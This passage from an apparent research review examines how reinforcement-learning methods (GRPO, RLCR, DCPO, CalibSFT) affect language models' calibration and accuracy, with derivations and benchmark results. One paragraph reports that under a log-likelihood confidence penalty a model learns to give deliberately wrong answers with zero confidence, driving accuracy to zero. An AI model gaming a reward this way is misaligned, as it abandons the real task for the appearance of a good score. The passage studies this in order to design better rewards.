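| Qwen2.5-7B (Damani and colleagues) | Stated | Six other sets | 53.3% → 53.9% | 0.40 → 0.46 | 0.54 → 0.50 |
| Qwen3-8B (Damani and colleagues) | Stated | Six other sets | 62.8% → 65.5% | 0.28 → 0.29 | 0.59 → 0.62 |

ECE fell in every row except the two in which models trained on HotpotQA were tested on other tasks. Most of the improvement probably came from higher accuracy. In Yaldiz and colleagues' experiment, for instance, accuracy rose by 5.9 points and ECE fell by 5.0, while the GRPO models still gave most answers a probability near 1. *Know When You're Wrong* reaches the same conclusion about its own GRPO run, in which AUROC rose only from 0.806 to 0.809.

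The 32-billion-parameter model is an exception. Its accuracy fell by 14 points, yet its ECE improved, so it must have become less confident. Its AUROC also rose. Rewarding only correctness can therefore coincide with more reliable confidence, at least in models that already write long, self-checking traces. However, the AIME sets contain only 60 problems, and Zeng and colleagues compared finished models from different developers instead of running a controlled experiment.

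Outside the training domain, the evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration is weaker than Damani and colleagues suggest. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 0.06 with Qwen2.5-7B but hardly changed with Qwen3-8B or OLMo-2-7B. The prompt may also explain part of that rise. When they asked the trained Qwen2.5-7B to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence as a number, its ECE was 0.39, about the same as before training.

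Much of the overconfidence also predates RLVR. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models are significantly worse calibrated than base models.

### Outcomes that are random by nature

Some questions can't be answered with certainty, such as whether a particular experiment will succeed. A developer can train a model to forecast the answers by rewarding the log-likelihood of what happened. When the model gives an event probability q, the reward is log q if the event occurs and log(1 − q) if it doesn't. The expected reward is highest when q equals the true probability.

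Bereket and Leskovec's *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) found that GRPO nevertheless produces overconfident forecasts with this reward. In a simulation with 20 categories of event, each with its own probability, GRPO drove every forecast to 0.01 or 0.99, the most extreme values available. ECE was 0.239, compared with 0.005 or less for PPO and for RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other responses. They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether switching off a gene would strongly affect a cell. ECE was 0.292 with GRPO and at most 0.040 with the alternatives. Accuracy was nearly the same for all methods, so it would not have revealed the problem on its own.

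The cause is GRPO's division by the standard deviation. To see how this works in a simplified case, suppose all forecasts in a group are close to q, with a small standard deviation s, and the event has a true probability p.

| | Event happens | Event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the reward of raising the forecast | 1/q | −1/(1 − q) |
| Standard deviation of the group's rewards | s/q | s/(1 − q) |
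| Effect after division | 1/s | −1/s |

Without the division, the average effect is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero when q equals p. With the division, it is (2p − 1)/s, which is positive whenever p is above one half, however high the forecast already is. Training on events with a 70% chance therefore pushes forecasts towards certainty, because the division removes the extra penalty that a confident forecast should receive when it is wrong.

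When Bereket and Leskovec removed the division, GRPO's ECE fell to 0.002 in the simulation and 0.036 on the gene data. Their result matters for developers who want to use GRPO to reward good confidence estimates, but it doesn't explain overconfidence after ordinary RLVR, where the reward doesn't depend on stated confidence.

### Adding a Brier term to the reward

RLCR, the method that Damani and colleagues propose, has the model state a confidence q after its answer and uses the reward

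reward = correct − (q − correct)²

If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, stating a confidence of q = 0.3 gives a reward of 1 − 0.49 = 0.51 when it is right and −0.09 when it is wrong. The average is 0.3 × 0.51 − 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.09. Stating q = 1 gives 1 when the answer is right and −1 when it is wrong, for an average of −0.4.

In general, if p is the chance that the answer is right, the expected reward is

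p² − (q − p)²

Damani and colleagues' theorem follows from this formula. For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, the probability that the answer is right. The expected reward is then p², so the best answer is the one most likely to be right. Guessing is still rewarded, since a guess with a 30% chance of being right, stated with 30% confidence, gets 0.09 on average, while a wrong answer stated with zero confidence gets 0. But the model now states its low confidence along with the guess.

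The theorem doesn't hold for every scoring rule. If a log-likelihood penalty replaces the Brier term, an answer with a 30% chance of being correct, given with 30% confidence, earns −0.31 on average. The model does better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns 0. A model trained this way on a toy prediction task did that and had an accuracy of zero, though the same reward caused no collapse on HotpotQA. Training on the Brier term alone also reduced accuracy to zero.

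On HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B had an ECE of 0.03 after RLCR and 0.37 after RLVR, with nearly the same accuracy (62.1% and 63.0%). On the six other test sets, ECE was 0.21 after RLCR and 0.46 after RLVR. When Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics instead, RLCR's ECE was 0.10 on mathematics and 0.25 elsewhere, compared with 0.26 and 0.49 for RLVR. The gain was smaller for Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA, where ECE fell from 0.36 to 0.23. Damani and colleagues left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation in these runs.

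A separate classifier trained on the RLVR model's right and wrong answers did nearly as well on HotpotQA, with an ECE of 0.07, but its ECE was 0.24 on the other datasets. It also requires a second large model. Giving abstentions a reward of 0.5 was less effective, leaving ECE at 0.31 on HotpotQA. That reward teaches a model only whether its chance of being right is above one half.

### Do accuracy and calibration conflict?

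Ma and colleagues claim that improving calibration in an overconfident model conflicts with improving its accuracy. They argue that calibration requires lower confidence, but confident responses are more often correct, so making them rarer also lowers accuracy.

Ma and colleagues' result is compatible with the RLCR theorem. Their result concerns the direction of a single update, while the theorem identifies the answer and confidence with the highest reward. Two goals can have the same best solution even if their updates point in different directions during training.

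Their proof also depends on holding accuracy fixed when it differentiates the calibration error, although the error as they define it depends on accuracy. Suppose the error is (c − p)², where c is the average confidence and p the success rate. With the missing term included, the alignment between the two gradients, in the paper's own measure, is

2 × (c − p) × p(1 − p) × (1 − d)

where d is the average confidence of correct responses minus that of wrong ones. Since d can't exceed 1, this is never negative for an overconfident model. Raising accuracy closes the gap at least as fast as rising confidence widens it. The conflict therefore applies to methods that treat accuracy as a fixed target, not to calibration error in general.

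RLCR has a different drawback, which is that it gives hard prompts less weight. If the model states confidence q, a correct answer receives a reward of 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one receives −q², a difference of 2q. When q is near 1, this is about twice the difference under a plain 0/1 reward. But when the model honestly states 0.1 on the hard prompt from the earlier example, the difference is only 0.2, compared with 1.8 on the easy prompt. A calibrated model trained with RLCR in effect maximizes p², which gives the hard prompt a ninth of the easy one's weight on ∇p. Maximizing log p would give the hard prompt nine times the easy one's weight.

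Ma and colleagues' accuracy results fit this pattern. On MATH-500, which is easy for Qwen3-8B, RLCR scored 90.2% and GRPO 88.0% when both had to state a confidence. On AIME 2024, RLCR scored 32.8% and GRPO 40.0%, a difference of about two problems out of 30. For Llama-3.1-8B, which solved only 21.4% of MATH problems before training, RLCR reached 28.8% and GRPO 36.3%. The explanation is uncertain because dividing by the standard deviation would cancel the factor 2q in groups where every response states the same confidence.

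The paper's own method, DCPO, avoids this issue by training the two goals separately. The correctness reward updates only the reasoning and answer tokens, and a confidence reward updates only the tokens that state the confidence. Over the five mathematics benchmarks, DCPO averaged 60.8% accuracy with an ECE of 0.128, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 for RLCR. GRPO averaged 60.4% when it was not asked to state its confidence and 57.4% when it was, so RLCR's accuracy is 0.9 points below GRPO's when both models answer in the same format, rather than 3.9.

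Separation isn't always better. Damani and colleagues tested a similar design, applying the Brier reward only to the uncertainty analysis and stated confidence of a finished RLVR model. Calibration was worse than with RLCR, with an ECE on HotpotQA of 0.08 compared with 0.03, and accuracy differed by no more than 0.1 points.

DCPO's confidence reward is also biased in theory. It penalizes the absolute distance between the stated confidence and a target halfway between the group's pass rate and the response's own correctness (0 or 1). If the pass rate is 0.3 and the model can't distinguish its right responses from its wrong ones, the target is 0.15 for the 70% that are wrong and 0.65 for the rest. The average distance is smallest at the median target, 0.15, so the reward is highest when the stated confidence is half the true chance of being right. DCPO's optimality theorem assumes a scoring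 rule without this bias. The low measured ECE suggests that the bias does limited harm in practice, perhaps because the model can partly distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

### Getting models to express doubt

A confidence reward can reinforce only the values that a model states. Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses per question from three models and found that fewer than 5% stated a confidence below 0.5, even though many answers were wrong. They prove that the update to each confidence value is proportional to how often the model samples it. Suppose an answer has a 0.3 chance of being correct and the model chooses between stating 0.3 and 0.9. If it states 0.3 only 1% of the time, the update towards 0.3 is about 25 times weaker than if it chose each value equally often.

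Training Qwen3-8B with RLCR lowered ECE but didn't raise AUROC. The model shifted its confidence between a few high values but didn't get better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Its accuracy was 39.1 points lower on Minerva than on MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7 points lower.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, adds a round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, using the halfway targets described above. It draws equal numbers of responses for each target value, so the model learns to state low confidence as well as high. Across 16 benchmarks, starting reinforcement learning from this model improved calibration and AUROC for all five methods they tested, while accuracy stayed similar.

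*Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025) describes a simpler version without reinforcement learning. The confidence label for each question is the share of the model's sampled answers that are correct, with failed answers kept in the count. Fine-tuning trains the model only on the tokens that state its confidence.

Long answers need a finer signal because one response can contain many claims, some right and some wrong. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) argues that a Brier reward works poorly with GRPO in this setting because differences in reward mostly reflect which claims each response makes. It instead proposes training on pairs of responses that make the same claims with different confidence, and preferring the one whose confidence better matches which claims are true.

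CalibSFT also shows how a developer can keep the benefit of filtering and still use the information in incorrect responses. It trains the model's reasoning and answers only on correct responses, but trains its stated confidence on both correct and incorrect ones.
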